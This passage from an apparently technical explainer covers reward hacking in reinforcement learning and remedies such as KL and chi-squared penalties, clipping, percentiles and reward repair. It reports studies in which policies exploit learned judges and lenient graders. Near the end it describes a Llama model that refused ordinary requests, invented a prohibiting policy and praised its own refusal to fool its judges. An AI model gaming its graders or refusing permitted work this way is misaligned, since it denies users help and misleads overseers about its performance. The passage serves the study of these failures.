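Judges that gave a score without first writing out their reasoning all led to severe reward hacking. The training judge's score usually climbed to the maximum of 9, while the true score eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this. The judge with 14 billion parameters agreed closely with the large model on ordinary responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that accuracy did not prevent reward hacking.

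Liu and colleagues then used this judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every resulting policy exploited the judge similarly. However, their training method divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards for responses to the same prompt. If that standard deviation is 0.2, a weight of 0.1 subtracts only 0.02 points per nat of KL divergence. The experiment is good evidence that the small weights developers commonly use don't prevent this exploitation, but a much stronger penalty might have kept the model closer to its original behaviour.

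With pass-or-fail rewards, the penalty can't remove some mistakes for a simpler reason: they earn the same reward as correct answers. Suppose a base gives the correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the grading program accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer the rest of the time. Both kinds of accepted answer earn 1, so the Boltzmann formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong at every temperature.

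Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how actual training departs from this result in *Wrong the Same Way*. They used a tiny network that multiplies single digits, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each of 64 problems, the grading program accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. At the start of training, the wrong answer held, on average across problems, about 13% of the total probability of the two accepted answers.

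When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, unpenalised training reduced this share to about 2.5%. Any given wrong answer was rejected on most problems, and because all the problems shared the network's weights, training against it there also made it less likely on the one problem that accepted it. A KL weight of 0.3 returned the share to its starting level, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten runs. Some of that loss comes from rejected answers, which the policy still sometimes gives because the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one rise only 28-fold at τ = 0.3.

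When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, plain gradient descent trained the model to give that answer every time. A KL penalty can help in this case because the optimum under the penalty keeps the base's mixture of right and wrong answers. With Adam, a more common optimiser, the share of wrong answers barely changed on average at the chosen learning rate but rose sharply at a higher one. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the base's mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

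Random grading mistakes are much less harmful than a wrong answer that always passes. Suppose a grading program accepts each correct answer with probability A and each wrong answer with probability B. Their average rewards are then A and B, so the Boltzmann formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp((A − B)/τ). The policy improves on the base whenever A is larger than B. With A = 0.9, B = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, the odds rise 148-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for perfect grading.

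Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same boundary when they added noise to the grading of Python programs. A model with 3 billion parameters improved if A was larger than B and got worse if it was smaller. In their mathematical model of unpenalised training, noise only slows learning as long as A is larger than B. But a single acceptance rate for all wrong answers can't represent a loophole. If one wrong answer always passes, it earns at least as much reward as a correct answer, even if the grader rejects nearly every other wrong answer.

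### Matching the remedy to the error

A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence responds less strongly to a large estimate. This divergence is the base's average of (w − 1)², where w is the density ratio. Maximising expected value minus τ/2 times this divergence gives

w(a) = max(0, (Q(a) − λ)/τ)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows in proportion to the value, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. For small departures from the base the two penalties nearly agree at the same τ. In the three-action example at τ = 1, raising action 3's estimate from 3 to 8 increases its probability from 0.027 to 0.076. The estimate would have to reach about 51 before the policy chose it half the time.

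The chi-squared divergence also makes the heavy-tailed construction expensive. With the power law and a threshold of 1,000, that policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average overestimate under π − average overestimate under π0 ≤ √(χ² × variance of the errors under π0)

This guarantee requires only a finite variance, while the guarantee from the KL penalty requires a finite average of exp(Δr/τ). Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n uses a chi-squared penalty. This penalty also heavily penalizes rare good actions. A policy that always gives an answer with a base probability of one in a million has a chi-squared divergence from the base of about a million, compared with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

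Bounding the reward limits the size of each error. If the program clips all estimates at 4, action 3's probability after the mistake is 0.12 instead of 0.88. Clipping can also hide differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no incentive to distinguish a huge gain or loss from an even larger one. They also warn against averaging the rewards and then applying a bounded function to the average. Once that function is nearly flat, raising the average adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best policies reduce their divergence from the base towards zero. With a heavy-tailed reward, they can do this and still keep a high average through a few extreme responses.

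A quantile transform replaces each value by its percentile among responses from the base. If ties are rare, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest density ratio is

1/(τ(1 − exp(−1/τ)))

This cap is about 10 at τ = 0.1, nearly the same as for a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth. Like a quantilizer, the transform uses only the ranking, so raising action 3's estimate from 3 to 8 changes nothing. However, a bad action that is wrongly ranked first still gains probability.

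Pessimism about uncertain values helps if the program can identify unreliable estimates. Suppose five reward models score action 3 at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 28. Using the lowest score, 2, instead of the average, 8, gives the action a probability of 0.018 at τ = 1. As with soft actor-critic's two critics, taking the lowest score doesn't help with errors that all the models share.

A better base helps when the designer knows that some actions are bad but can't be sure the reward reflects this. Lowering action 3's base probability from 0.01 to one in a million reduces its probability after the mistake from 0.88 to 0.0007. If a grading program always accepts certain wrong answers, raising the temperature doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong, but lowering that proportion in the base lowers it in the penalised optimum at every temperature.

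| Remedy at τ = 1 | Probability of action 3, estimate 8 | Error it addresses | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | | |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.076 | Rare, very large overestimates | Moderate errors on common actions |
| Clipping at 4 | 0.12 | Estimates beyond a known range | Errors within the range |
| Percentiles | 0.012 | Wrong sizes with the right ranking | Wrong rankings |
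| Lowest of five scores | 0.018 | Errors on which models disagree | Errors the models share |
| Base probability of one in a million | 0.0007 | Actions known to be bad | Bad actions nobody anticipated |

All these remedies limit the effect of a wrong reward, but more human judgements can sometimes correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a designer's flawed reward and learn a correction to it. Their method repeatedly does the following:

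1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy.
3. Where the comparisons contradict the original reward, learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward of the rejected behaviour.

The researchers tested their method on simulated problems whose rewards had known flaws. In one, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that no other cars could join. The others involved insulin doses, pandemic rules and watering tomatoes. The method outperformed policies trained to optimise the flawed reward and stay close to a reference policy, even with the best of several measures of closeness. The reference policies were often too poor for staying close to them to be a good substitute for a correct reward.

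These results come from three runs per problem and use comparisons simulated from the true reward rather than made by people. Corrected rewards can also have flaws. On the insulin problem, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that longer training on the corrected reward eventually worsened performance.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent score falls. The independent score must not be used in training, and developers need to measure it throughout because the best version of the policy may appear long before training ends. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, anyone looking only at the training judge's score would have concluded that the policy was steadily improving.

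An independent score can fail too, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to read the responses. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before scoring, the true score rose along with the training score, but the Llama model had learned to deceive both judges. It refused ordinary requests, invented a policy that prohibited them, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than a hundred responses and found this pattern in all of them. The model also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and ranked above several much stronger models.

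Developers can also check which actions account for the divergence. After the error in the three-action example, the policy is 3.71 nats from the base at τ = 1. Action 3 contributes 3.94 nats, and the other two contribute slightly negative amounts. With correct estimates, the total is 0.15 nats, and action 3 contributes about half. A policy that has discovered a rare good answer would look similar, so a person or a trusted test has to examine the responses with the largest density ratios to tell the cases apart.

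The timing of the divergence also matters. If a policy departs sharply from the base in its first few replies and then follows a simple pattern with almost no further divergence, the early replies may have created a context in which the base assigns high probability to strange behaviour. A low average divergence per token would hide this.

Estimating the soft value from base samples of increasing size is a useful test for heavy tails. If each tenfold increase in sample size produces a higher estimate, a few extreme rewards probably dominate the average. An estimate that levels off is weaker evidence against heavy tails, since the sample may have missed the extreme rewards.

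With a grading program, it also helps to check whether the model already gives the same wrongly accepted answer to many problems. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other removed wrong answers specific to single problems. The grading program's score was at least 0.973 after training with either repair, but true accuracy was higher when the shared answer was removed, by 8 percentage points at the chosen learning rate and by 38 at a larger one.
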